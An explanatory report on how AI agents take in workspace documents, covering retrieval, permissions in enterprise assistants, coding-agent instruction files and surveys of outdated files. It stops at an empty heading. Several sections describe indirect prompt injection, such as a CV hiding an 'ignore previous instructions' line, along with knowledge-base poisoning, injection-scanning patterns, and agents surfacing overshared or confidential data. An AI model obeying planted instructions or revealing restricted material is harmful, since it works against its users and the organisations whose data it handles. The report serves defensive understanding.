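# Workspaces as knowledge bases for AI agents: what agents can read and how it shapes what they do

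## How documents in a workspace reach an AI agent

An AI agent is a large language model that uses tools in a loop. It picks an action, such as opening a file or searching a mailbox, receives the result and picks the next action, until it finishes the task or stops. Training gives the model general knowledge, but rarely details such as a particular company's spending limit for hotels or the command that builds a particular program. The agent has to get these from documents such as policies, meeting notes, messages, code and files that explain how a team works. People wrote most of these documents for readers other than the agent, some of them years ago. Any errors in them can end up in the agent's answers, emails or changes to a program.

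The place where the documents are kept is usually called a workspace, and the word has two senses. It can mean an organisation's shared documents, mail, chat and records. Many people write to this kind of workspace, and an agent reaches it through connectors, which are links that let the agent search or read another application. It can also mean the folder that one agent runs in. In the documentation of OpenClaw, an agent program that people can reach through chat services such as WhatsApp, the workspace is the agent's only working directory. An agent can have both kinds of workspace. For example, a coding agent may run in a folder that holds a copy of a company's software and search the company's wiki through a connector. In either sense, the knowledge base is the part of the workspace that the agent consults for facts or instructions.

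### What the model has before it

A model cannot open files itself. It works only from its context, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as the set of tokens (words or fragments of words) included when sampling from the model. At each turn the harness, the software around the model, sends it the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and everything gathered so far. If the model responds with a tool call, such as a request to open a file, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the context and sends the longer text back. A document therefore affects the work only once some of its text has entered the context, unless the model was trained on it. That text is then part of the same sequence of tokens as the user's request.

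A model's context has limited room, so a harness has to leave out most of a large workspace. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also reports that models recall details less accurately as the context grows, which it attributes partly to the transformer architecture, in which n tokens give n² pairwise relationships. Text enters the context in three ways: the harness loads certain files at the start of every session, a search retrieves passages that resemble the request, or the agent opens a file with a tool.

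### Files loaded at the start of a session

Coding agents are the clearest example of this route. A project keeps an instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with build commands, conventions and warnings, and the harness puts it in the context before the agent starts work. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes how Codex, the company's coding agent, does this. Codex looks for a global file in the user's settings folder, then walks from the project's root folder down to the folder where the user started it, taking at most one file from each. It joins the files with blank lines and stops adding more once they reach 32 KiB, unless the user raises the limit. OpenAI explains that files closer to the current folder override earlier ones "because they appear later in the combined prompt", so Codex relies on the position of the text to settle conflicts that ordinary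 software would settle with a precedence rule.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also joins the files it finds in the working folder and every folder above it. Anthropic warns that if two instructions contradict each other, the model may pick between them arbitrarily. OpenClaw inserts its files into the system prompt, while Claude Code delivers its own as a user message just after the system prompt.

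The copy in the context can also become outdated when the file on disk changes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code does not reread the instruction file at each turn, so a correction made during a session usually takes effect only in the next session, unless the user compacts the conversation or opens the file from the memory menu. An agent several hours into a task may still be following an instruction that a colleague has since deleted.

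### Files the agent opens with a tool

Here the agent starts with little more than file names. It lists a folder, searches the files for a word, reads the first lines of a file that seems relevant, and reads the rest if it looks useful. Anthropic calls this approach "just in time". The agent keeps file paths, stored queries or web links, and loads the content only when the task requires it.

File names, folders and timestamps give an agent information about a document. In Anthropic's example, a file called test_utils.py probably has a different purpose in a folder of tests than in a folder of core program logic. Similarly, an agent that finds a travel policy for 2023 beside one for 2026 has a clue about which is current, which a paragraph taken from either file may lack. Exploring folders is slower than looking something up in a prepared index, and an agent with poor tools can waste its context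 on dead ends. But the agent reads the file as it is now, whereas an index may still hold last month's text. The agent may still read an outdated policy that someone left in the folder.

In practice, these routes overlap. For example, Claude Code loads an instruction file from a subfolder only when the agent first works with another file there, so which of these instructions the agent gets depends on where it explores.

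### Notes the agent wrote itself

Agents also read their own memory, which consists of notes they saved in earlier sessions. Anthropic gives the example of a Claude model playing Pokémon, which kept tallies over thousands of game steps and read its notes after each context reset to continue playing. Claude Code keeps such notes in a folder for each project, with an index called MEMORY.md and separate files by topic. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever is less, at the start of every session. The agent opens the topic files with its tools when it needs them.

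Memory thus arrives by routes already described, but it differs from other documents in that the model writes it and decides what to include. If the model takes a fact from an outdated page, the note can stay wrong after the page is corrected, because notes in Claude Code remain until the user or the agent edits or deletes them. The harness records when the agent wrote a note, which shows how old the note is but not how old the fact already was.

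### Passages found by search

Search suits a workspace that is too large to browse. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a knowledge base for relevant passages and puts them in the context before the model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the name and the general method, joining a text-generating model to an index of Wikipedia.

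Before any question came in, Lewis and colleagues cut every article into passages of 100 words, 21 million in all. A neural network called an encoder then converted each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects had similar vectors. When a question came in, a second encoder converted it into a vector too, and the system kept the k passages whose vectors matched it best (k was 5 or 10 during training). The system joined each of these passages to the question before passing it to the generator.

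In one version of their system the generator worked on each passage separately, and the system weighted the results by the probability p(z | x) that the retriever gave to passage z for question x:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top k passages z

where y is the answer. Present-day systems more often paste the top k passages into a single prompt. The weights then disappear, and a passage that barely made the list stands beside the best match as one more paragraph.

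The usual measure of the match is now cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the vector of the question and d that of the passage. The product q · d multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are the vectors' lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Lewis and colleagues ranked by q · d alone, which gives the same order whenever all passage vectors have equal length. Keyword search is still used too, and in their tests an older word-matching method, BM25, did better than the vectors on a fact-checking task, perhaps because the claims centred on names.

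A search can work as designed and still mislead, as an invented example shows. A company's workspace contains 40,000 passages of about 100 words each, or four million words, far more than fits in a context window of a million tokens. One passage, from the 2023 travel policy, reads "Employees may spend up to 180 euros per night on a hotel". Another, from the 2026 version that replaced it, reads "Accommodation: maximum 140 euros, booked through the portal". An employee asks the agent how much she may spend per night on a hotel. The old passage has a cosine similarity of 0.94 to her question and the new one 0.91, because the old wording is closer to hers. The harness passes on only the top passage (k = 1), so the agent answers 180 euros and cites a genuine company document. Unless it chose to search again, a more capable model would have no better grounds for an answer, because nothing in its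 context indicates that a second version exists.

With k = 2, both passages reach the model, which then has to choose between them. It can choose well only if the passages include dates, and splitting the documents may have removed them. If the date is on the title page and the hotel limit is in section 4, a 100-word passage from section 4 has no date.

Both scores in the example are correct, because cosine similarity measures closeness of topic and wording, and both passages are about the price of a hotel room. It does not measure whether a policy still applies. *TEMPS* (2026), a proposal for adding time to retrieval, attributes this gap to encoders such as BERT, which are not trained to make temporal distinctions. It adds that a symmetric measure like cosine gives the same score to "day contained in year" and "year contains day". *Re3* (2025) likewise argues that vector search improved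 the matching of meaning but ignored time.

Adding dates to the ranking improves retrieval somewhat. *TimelyRAG* (2026) compares several remedies on documents that overlap and change. Writing the date into a keyword query gave a retrieval score of 0.15, and letting a language model re-rank the results by text and date gave 0.19. A filter that used the known correct dates, which no real system has, reached 0.33. Even correct dates would not always identify the document in force. For example, a draft of the travel policy for 2027 would be the newest file in the folder but not yet in effect.

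A small test in the original RAG paper shows how closely the answers follow the index. Lewis and colleagues took 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?", once with an index of Wikipedia from each date. With the 2016 index, 70% of the answers matched the leaders of 2016 and 4% matched those of 2018. With the 2018 index, 68% matched the leaders of 2018 and 12% matched those of 2016. They ran the test to show that a new index updates the system without retraining. The results support that, but they also show that an old index usually produced old answers. The generator had only 400 million parameters, which is small by present standards, and a larger model with more knowledge from training might contradict the index more often.

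### No barrier between information and instruction

Whatever route it takes, a document ends up as tokens in the same sequence as the agent's instructions, and the model has no built-in mechanism for marking which tokens are instructions and which are material. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. A programmer can use a parameterised query to send a database a command and user input separately, so the database never runs the input as a command. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. The post gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. Hiding instructions in content an agent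 reads, so that it treats them as commands, is called indirect prompt injection.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the point formally. In their model, a developer's trusted text and a stranger's untrusted text pass through the same embedding function, which assigns each token a vector. The word "write" gets the same vector in a system prompt and in a spam email. Now suppose an ideal detector has to tell, from one internal representation, which kind of text it came from, with both kinds equally likely. Its lowest possible error rate is

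P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the representations of trusted and untrusted text have identical distributions and 1 if the distributions do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.9 the best possible detector is still wrong 5% of the time. From this and two further steps Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection.

The detector result has limits. The overlap is obvious for single tokens, but Pant and colleagues assume it without proof for the representations that the model later computes from the whole context, where a real defence would operate. Their theorem also rules out only a guarantee. It does not estimate how often attacks succeed, and it does not cover systems in which separate software decides whether a tool may run. Still, practical advice elsewhere is consistent with this result. According to *A Lifecycle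 and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), delimiters, role labels and written warnings around untrusted text are useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

The missing barrier that lets an agent obey a line in a stranger's CV also means it can ignore an instruction file its owner wants followed. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md files as "context, not enforced configuration" and doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them strictly. It directs users who need to block an action to use hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed points regardless of what the model decides.

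### Outdated, false and instruction-bearing documents

Three faults in documents matter for the evidence on agents, and the travel policy can illustrate them. An outdated document, which many papers call "stale", is genuine and was once right but no longer applies, like the 2023 version of the policy. A false document contains claims that were never right, such as a forged policy with a 400-euro limit that someone slipped into the shared drive. Placing false or manipulative text where an agent will retrieve it is called knowledge-base poisoning. An instruction-bearing document contains text addressed to the agent, such as an instruction in white type at the foot of the policy to send the traveller's passport details to an outside address.

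An outdated document can reach an agent simply because a colleague forgot to delete it, while a forgery has to be planted by someone who can write to a place the agent reads. Fact-checking may not catch a document with a hidden order, because the document may contain no false statements. These faults can also combine. For example, a CLAUDE.md file with a build command that the project dropped last year is outdated, and the agent is also supposed to obey it.

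A false document can mislead an agent only if the agent finds it and then believes it, and experiments can test these two steps separately. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) wrote false guides to software vulnerabilities that were presented as expert knowledge and contained no direct instructions to the agent. In some trials they put the false guide directly into the agent's context, while in others it had to be retrieved by a search over 8,651 write-ups. When an attack failed in the full runs, it was often because the agent had retrieved the guide but rejected it based on stronger evidence, such as code it could inspect.

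Research on attacks does not always separate false content from hidden instructions. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 135 studies and sorts the attacks by the point where the attacker first acts. Of 64 attack papers, 42 fall under poisoning the knowledge base before any search, and only one falls under exploiting text after it is retrieved. Several of the 42 describe attacks that plant passages containing commands, so the low count in the second category does not mean that documents carrying instructions are rare in the literature. The survey has no separate category for outdated documents because it is about security.

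Several kinds of evidence bear on these faults. Product documentation describes how a company intends its product to load files and apply permissions, but the product does not always behave that way. Surveys of real files can measure how many instruction files have fallen behind the code they describe, but not what harm follows. Establishing cause and effect requires controlled experiments, which change a document and compare the agent's answers or actions. Their results apply to the models and the often small, artificial knowledge bases tested. A demonstration on a product in use proves that an attack worked against a particular version, but does not show how often it would work or whether anyone outside the research team has tried it. Formal guarantees prove that certain actions cannot happen as long as the design's assumptions hold. One common assumption is that the system knows the provenance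 of each piece of text (where it came from and who could have changed it).

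## What agents are allowed to read: product documentation and source code

The account an agent uses to search a company's workspace determines which documents it can read. In some products, the agent uses the permissions of the person asking. In others, it has its own permissions, which may cover documents that person cannot open.

### Agents that read with the user's permissions

OpenAI chose the first arrangement for company knowledge, a feature that lets ChatGPT search the applications a company has connected, such as Slack, SharePoint, Google Drive and GitHub. OpenAI promised in the launch post, *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT*, that ChatGPT could access only what each user was already allowed to view. The feature is now a plugin, and the current help page, *Company knowledge in ChatGPT*, repeats the rule. Installing the plugin does not by itself give an employee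 access. Some sources are enabled by default, depending on the plan, and an administrator may have to enable others. The employee then signs in to her own account with the provider, if the application requires it. ChatGPT may also use the plugin when she has not selected it, so an ordinary request can trigger a search of company files.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, follows the same rule. It reaches mail, chats, calendars and documents through an interface called Microsoft Graph. Microsoft says it shows only organisational data that the user has permission to view. According to a Microsoft training page, this check is part of the search itself. The index applies the user's access rights, and the step that gathers material for an answer opens only what the current user may open.

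Checking permissions during the search is much safer than fetching everything and instructing the model to keep some of it secret. If the search leaves out a forbidden document, its text never enters the context, so no question can get the model to repeat it. A model that has the text may reveal it despite its instructions.

The rule also means two colleagues can get answers to the same question from different knowledge bases. Suppose only human resources can open the draft of next year's travel policy. An employee there may get an answer based on the draft, while someone in sales gets one based on the current policy. Neither can tell from the answer alone which documents the search left out for the other.

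### Oversharing

Checking file permissions protects a document only if the permissions are right, and they are often wider than the owner intended. This problem, called oversharing, is one of the most common risks organisations face when they deploy Copilot, according to Microsoft.

Much oversharing builds up over years. John's Fortune article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (2026) mentions sites open to the whole company, public links and group access that no one has reviewed for years. *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) points out that a link that works for everyone in the company automatically makes the material available to Copilot. Large groups add to the problem because giving a group access gives it to every member, including people who join long afterwards. Microsoft's *What's New in Security & Compliance for SharePoint*,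 a set of slides for administrators, calls such groups "the hidden multiplier of oversharing".

The sketch that prompted John's article shows what an agent changes when permissions are wrong. A fictional employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help with her goals for the first quarter. Copilot finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and advises her to plan around the end of her job in February. Brenda did not know the file existed. In a real company with the wrong permissions, she could have opened it herself despite the warning in its name, but she would have had to find it first. A search that covers everything she may open can bring it up simply because it mentions her role and the same quarter.

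Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, told John of many cases in which agents had revealed material information to employees who should not have had access to it. He named no companies and gave no figures or documents, and Zenity has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells products that monitor agents. His explanation is easier to assess. He argues that the people who designed company permission systems assumed enough friction would deter a curious employee, whereas an agent keeps searching after failed attempts.

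*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. The survey comes from CoreView, a software vendor, and measures concern among security leaders rather than the number of leaks.

Microsoft's reply is that Copilot respects permissions. This is compatible with what Bargury describes, because the two are using different standards. Let A be the set of documents that the current settings let an employee open, and I the set that her employer means her to open. Copilot stays within A, as Microsoft maintains. The documents it can wrongly reveal are those in A but not in I:

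overshared documents = A \ I

Even before the agent was introduced, a patient employee could have found the documents in this set by hand, but the agent makes it much more likely that someone will find them.

The direct remedy is to reduce what agents can read. Microsoft gives administrators reports that identify sites with potentially overshared content and lets them ask the site owners to review access. Bargury doubts that this is enough. People Matters quotes him comparing keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach to a game of Whac-a-Mole. He advises companies to assume that agents will find the data and to focus on detecting this quickly. His company sells detection, but companies can both restrict access and use detection.

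### The Copilot email fault

Controls other than permissions can also fail. A company can label an email confidential and set a data loss prevention policy, which restricts what software may do with labeled material. Copilot should then ignore the email, even though the user is allowed to read it.

In early 2026, Copilot Chat was summarising emails with a confidential label from users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft identified the fault on 21 January and tracked it as CW1226324. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* quotes the company's advisory, which attributes the fault to a code issue. Knutsson adds in *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* that Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February and has not disclosed how many organisations the fault affected.

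ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, but that the behaviour fell short of the intended design, which excludes protected content from Copilot. The first claim is plausible, since users had written the emails and stored them in their own folders. But it covers only who could see the text. The companies had also decided that Copilot should not process it, and Copilot processed it anyway for some weeks.

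A customer relying on the documentation in late January would have believed that Copilot was skipping the labelled emails. The permission rules above also come from the makers' own pages, not independent tests.

### Agents with grants of their own

Notion, whose application holds teams' documents and databases, offers both arrangements. Its ordinary assistant, Notion AI, acts as the user and can see whatever the user can see. Teams can also set up a Custom Agent for a particular job. According to Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions*, written while the feature was in beta, such an agent can use only the pages, databases and applications that someone has explicitly granted it. It inherits no permissions from its creator or user.

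Notion illustrates this with BudgetBot. A finance team creates the agent and gives it access to private pages with budget templates, approval workflows and spending guidelines. The team then shares the agent with the heads of other departments, giving them "can view and interact" access. They cannot open the finance pages, but they can ask BudgetBot about them, and Notion says the answers may range from a quick summary to a document's full content.

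So two lists decide what a person can learn: the pages she can open and the agents she can use. If V(u) is the set of pages that user u can open, and G(a₁) to G(aₙ) are the sets granted to the n agents she can use, then the most she can learn is

R(u) = V(u) ∪ G(a₁) ∪ … ∪ G(aₙ)

This is an upper limit, because she sees only what an agent includes in its answers. With an assistant that acts as the user, R(u) equals V(u).

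Notion warns about a case that follows from the formula. Suppose the finance team removes a department head's access to a private page. V(u) shrinks, but the page is still in BudgetBot's grants, so she may still get its content by asking the agent. To prevent this, the team has to remove the page from the agent's grants or remove her from the agent's users. The same problem occurs in a database whose rows have separate permissions. BudgetBot answers with its own access, so a manager who can see only her department's row may learn what is in the others.

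If the finance team has also given the agent permission to edit, users can tell it to change pages they cannot open themselves. For example, a department head could ask BudgetBot to raise the spending limit in a guideline she has never seen.

Editors and guests can also learn things from BudgetBot. Anyone with the higher access level, "can edit", can read all the conversations users have had with the agent, so if a department head asks what it would cost to close an office, the agent's editors can see the question. Guests cannot ask the agent questions, but they can read what it writes on pages shared with them, so they could see a weekly budget summary on such a page.

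Anyone who can view a page can let an agent view it, but giving the agent a higher level of access requires full access to the page. Read literally, this means that an employee with view-only access to a finance page could connect it to an agent whose users cannot read the page. By default, only workspace owners can create Custom Agents, which limits this risk. The agent also appears in the page's share menu, where the page's owner can remove it. Users can look up which resources an agent is connected to before they ask it anything, but this list and the share menu help only if someone checks them.

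BudgetBot reveals restricted material to people without permission to open it, as the finance team intended. If the team had connected a salary page by mistake, the same feature would leak its contents. Microsoft's reply would not apply in that case, because the person asking never had permission to see the page.

Grants also limit what can leave the workspace. Custom Agents can connect to outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving models access to tools. Notion's *Security best practices for Agent connections* explains that each server's tool names and descriptions enter the agent's context, and that the agent may send workspace content to the server when it calls a tool. Notion has not reviewed the custom servers that customers add. Since an agent cannot pass on a page it cannot read, Notion advises customers to give each agent as little access as possible.

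### One agent, several accounts

OpenAI's workspace agents can use either arrangement, depending on where someone runs them. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as shared agents that a team builds once and then uses in ChatGPT or Slack, including for scheduled work when no one is present. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains which account an agent uses to read a connected application.

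When an employee runs the agent in ChatGPT, it can use her own connection to the application if the application supports this. Her permissions then apply, as they do with company knowledge. In Slack, the agent generally uses a connection that belongs to the agent, that several people share or that the builder configured. OpenAI says this is because Slack cannot pause a run to make each user sign in. The overview does not define these connections further, but it appears to mean that the permissions of the account behind the connection apply, whoever asks the question.

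In a hypothetical case, a sales manager builds an agent that searches the company's files and connects it to her own account, which has access to a folder of discount agreements. A junior colleague asks the agent in ChatGPT about a certain customer's discount. The agent searches using his own connection and finds nothing. He then asks it again in a Slack channel, where the agent uses the manager's connection and quotes the agreement in a reply that everyone in the channel can see.

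OpenAI requires a separate permission to publish an agent with a shared connection, and administrators can withhold it from people who can otherwise build and publish agents. By default, a human must approve actions that write to another application. This requirement doesn't apply to the case above, in which the agent only reads.

The agent similarly does not carry its notes between ChatGPT and Slack. In ChatGPT it keeps separate notes for each user, while in Slack it keeps one set for each channel. A fact it saves while helping one member of a channel can therefore shape its answer to another member months later.

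### What a coding agent can open

A coding agent on a programmer's own machine usually also works with the user's permissions, but here the operating system enforces them. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines how this works by comparing the source code of eleven harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, OpenClaw and several open-source projects. Most of the versions compared date from July 2026.

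Pi, a minimal harness, runs its built-in tools with all the permissions of the person who started it. Codex and Gemini CLI can run commands in a sandbox, where the operating system restricts what they can do. On Linux, Codex's sandbox makes the file system read-only except for selected folders, so it limits what the agent can change far more than what it can read. OpenCode has no sandbox. It allows actions inside the project by default but asks the user before the agent goes outside the project or reads a .env file, where programmers often keep passwords and keys.

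None of the eleven searches code by comparing vectors. They find files by matching words and name patterns, and they load instruction files automatically.

### Which files the harness loads

OpenClaw expects a fixed set of files in its workspace. AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions, SOUL.md describes the agent's persona and limits, TOOLS.md contains the owner's notes on tools, IDENTITY.md gives the agent's name, and USER.md contains a profile of the user. A sixth file, BOOTSTRAP.md, guides the first run, and OpenClaw deletes it afterwards. The documentation does not specify whether the files enter the prompt in the order it lists them.

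When OpenClaw loads these files on the first turn of a new session, it skips blank ones, shortens long ones and marks the cut, and inserts one line in place of a missing file. TOOLS.md doesn't control which tools exist, so if the owner deletes a tool's entry there, the agent loses the advice about that tool but still has the tool itself.

OpenClaw does set an order of precedence for skills, which are folders of instructions for particular tasks. Workspace skills override the user's personal skills, which override the ones that come with the program. A folder copied from elsewhere can therefore replace a skill the owner relies on.

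Other harnesses look for different files and treat subfolders differently, as Barbaste and colleagues found:

| Harness | Instruction files at the start | Instruction files in subfolders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | GEMINI.md from the user's settings, extensions and the project, subject to folder trust | Added to the output of a tool |
| Mistral Vibe | AGENTS.md from the user and the project | Added when the agent reads a file beneath them |
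| OpenCode | The first it finds of AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and CONTEXT.md, plus files from web addresses | Added when the agent reads a file beneath them |
| OpenHands | AGENTS.md and .cursorrules, a format from the Cursor editor | Apply as rules for their own folder |
| Hermes | The first it finds of .hermes.md, AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules | Added to the output of a tool |

These differences matter when a project contains more than one such file. If a team keeps AGENTS.md up to date but forgets an old CLAUDE.md beside it, Hermes and OpenCode load only AGENTS.md, while Claude Code loads the outdated CLAUDE.md. Agents used by two programmers on the same project could then run different build commands, even though both harnesses are working correctly. OpenCode can also load text from web addresses, and that text can change even when no file in the project does.

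Harnesses also apply different levels of trust to projects that somebody else wrote. When Gemini CLI loads project files, it checks whether the user has marked the folder as trusted. Pi also checks trust, but only for extensions, skills, prompts and themes. It loads instruction files from any folder and, according to its documentation, cannot protect against injection through them. OpenHands loads project text inside markers that label it as untrusted.

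Hermes, from the company Nous Research, goes further and scans each instruction file for signs of prompt injection. The company's *Context Files* lists the patterns, which include phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", hidden HTML comments, invisible characters and commands that would send out a secret key. If a project file contains one of these, Hermes blocks the whole file and puts a notice in its place. Files that pass go into the prompt under a sentence telling the model that they "should be followed", so Hermes presents as instructions the kind of text that OpenHands labels untrusted.

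A scanner of this kind blocks some harmless files and lets through some misleading ones. If a project's security guide quoted an attack phrase as a warning, it would match the pattern, and the agent couldn't read any of the guide. Nous Research makes an exception for this reason, but only for the user's own SOUL.md, which Hermes loads with a warning. A false or outdated build command passes because it contains nothing suspicious. Nous Research advises users to review instruction files in projects they did not write.

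The model may also miss text in long files, because Hermes cuts the middle of any file that exceeds the limit and keeps only the beginning and end. In the company's example, 18,000 of 25,000 characters remain. The shortened text includes a marker suggesting that the agent open the full file, but the agent will miss any warning in the cut section unless it does so.

Source code is better evidence than documentation on these points because it shows exactly what a given version loads, but it goes out of date quickly. Barbaste and colleagues had to rely on a snapshot of Claude Code from March 2026 and note that the program on users' machines may differ. The version of Hermes they read used only the first matching file. The later documentation describes a chain of AGENTS.md files from the top of the project down to the working folder, and a personal override file that replaces AGENTS.md. The same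 page later repeats the loading order but omits the override file.

Reading the code can also show that a line from AGENTS.md is in the context when the model starts work, but not whether the model follows that line or whether the line improves or worsens the work.

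## What instruction files contain and how often they are out of date: surveys

A harness loads an instruction file whether or not its contents are still correct. Researchers can check thousands of these files on GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code, because the files, the code they describe and the date of every change are public. Public code repositories are therefore the part of the workspace that outsiders can measure.

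### What developers put in the files

For *Agent READMEs* (2025), Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories. They began with a dataset of repositories that coding agents had contributed to, kept those with at least five stars (GitHub users' marks of interest), and searched for CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and the file that GitHub Copilot reads. Two people labelled a sample of 332 files by hand, giving each file every label that applied from a set of 16. They agreed on 80.3% of the labels, and a third person settled the rest.

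In this sample, 75.9% of the files covered testing, 70.8% gave details such as coding style, 68.1% described the architecture, 65.1% the development process, and 63.0% how to build and run the program. Only 14.8% covered security and 14.5% performance. Most of the common topics cover things that change with the code. For example, a project's test instructions become out of date when it switches to another test tool.

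In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) examined 22,854 repositories with at least 1,000 stars and a change within the previous 90 days, whether or not they showed signs of agent use. An AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file appeared in 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 with the most stars. The median project's instructions were 818 words long.

Zarzycki used language models to split the files into statements and label them. On average, 52.6% of a project's statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions, and the rest were references such as commands and pointers. Zarzycki checked 60 statements by hand and agreed with the models' labels 82–83% of the time on rule versus description, but only 43–50% of the time on subject. The hand-made labels in *Agent READMEs* are therefore a better guide to topics. The models also labeled 74.0% of directives as giving no reason.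 A rule without a reason is harder to retire because later readers can't tell whether the problem it addressed still exists.

Of the projects in the census, 2,388 had both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. In 1,540 of these, CLAUDE.md simply pointed to AGENTS.md, which was useful because Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md directly until September 2026. Another 598 kept separate content in each file, so updating one can leave the other out of date.

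Mohsenimofidi and colleagues studied AGENTS.md files in 466 projects. According to Ghimire and Damian's *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), the study found that the files had no settled structure and gave agents instructions in five ways, including prohibitions.

### How often developers revise them

Estimates of how many files developers never edit after creating them vary widely. Zarzycki reports that half of the AGENTS.md files in the 466-project study had never changed. In Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' sample, between 33% and 41% of files had only one commit (a saved set of changes), depending on the agent. In the later census, developers had never edited only 18.2% of projects' instructions. Differences between the samples probably explain part of the variation, since the census covered only popular and recently active projects.

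When developers update an instruction file, they mostly add to it. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read 100 later commits and found that 66 added instructions, 32 corrected existing ones and at most 19 deleted any. One correction replaced the command "pnpm setup" with "pnpm run setup". The typical commit to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every type of file. If a developer adds a new rule without deleting the one it replaces, the agent gets both.

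A recent edit doesn't show that an instruction file is up to date. Someone may have added a line about tests yesterday but left an old folder name unchanged. To find such errors, researchers have to compare the text with the code.

### References to code that no longer exists

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, checked instruction files for outdated names with DOCER, a tool that others had built for ordinary project documentation. They randomly sampled 356 of 4,420 repositories with instruction files. DOCER picked out text that looked like the name of a function, file or other code element, then searched for each name in the code from when the instruction file first appeared and in the current code. A name found only in the earlier code counted as outdated.

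Of 18,048 references that were valid at the start, 230 (1.27%) named something that had since disappeared. These were in 82 repositories, or 23.0% of the sample. One instruction file named a function, runDAGs, that the project had apparently renamed when it rewrote its interface. Another named a conversion script that was no longer in the repository.

The two percentages look far apart because each repository had about 51 references on average. If a share s of references is outdated and the errors fall at random, the chance that a repository with k references contains at least one is

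1 − (1 − s)^k

If each reference has an independent probability s of being outdated, the chance that a repository with k references has at least one outdated reference is 1 − (1 − s)^k. With s = 0.0127 and k = 51, this is 48%. The real figure is lower, partly because outdated references cluster in some repositories. The median affected repository had one, but the worst had 20. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) uses the same formula for the chance that an agent relies on at least one outdated item when it consults k pieces of project knowledge. A low error rate can therefore affect a large share of tasks if each task draws on many items.

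Treude and Baltes call the 23.0% figure a "feasibility signal" rather than a precise measure of how common the problem is. When one of them inspected 50 of the flagged references, 32 were outdated, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear. DOCER's patterns also match ordinary English words, which raises the count, but the method misses any reference that developers added after the file's first version.

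Ghimire and Damian used a larger sample and looked at architecture. They took 3,602 instruction files from 3,346 projects and extracted 41,090 path claims, meaning mentions of a folder or file in the repository, such as "API handlers live in src/server/routes/". Their program could not find the path for 2,182 claims, or 5.3%. They then read 180 of these failures. Only 42% were real errors, and the rest were mostly placeholders, generated files or text that was not a repository path at all. The estimated rate of real errors is therefore

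0.053 × 0.42 ≈ 0.022

or 2.2%, with a 95% interval of 1.9% to 2.6%. README files, which projects write for human readers, had an estimated 3.5% in the same set of projects.

Gholinejad's figures are much higher. In 452 of the most-starred repositories, 22% of the paths in the median instruction file did not resolve. The rate fell to 9.5% after he excluded build folders and counted only references containing a slash. Much of the gap probably comes from how each program matches paths. If a file mentions utils/date.ts and the repository has packages/web/utils/date.ts, Ghimire and Damian count the path as found because it matches the end of a longer path, while Gholinejad counts it as unresolved. Gholinejad also uses the measurement to argue for his own tool, which checks for decay. He did not estimate how many unresolved paths were real errors, so the 2.2% is the better estimate of wrong paths.

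Neither study shows files simply getting worse with age. Gholinejad found that files left unchanged through more commits did not have more unresolved paths. Ghimire and Damian followed 44,732 claims that were correct when written, for a median of 1.7 months, and 2.6% became outdated. By the end of the study, developers had fixed 61% of the outdated claims, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The rest had been outdated for a median of 59 days. Half of the outdated claims whose removal date was known had become outdated within 20 days of being written, but the study was too short to record many claims that would take longer.

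About 56% of the real path errors had been wrong from the start rather than becoming outdated. Some named folders from a planned layout that nobody built, and others seem to have been invented.

### Rules the code already breaks

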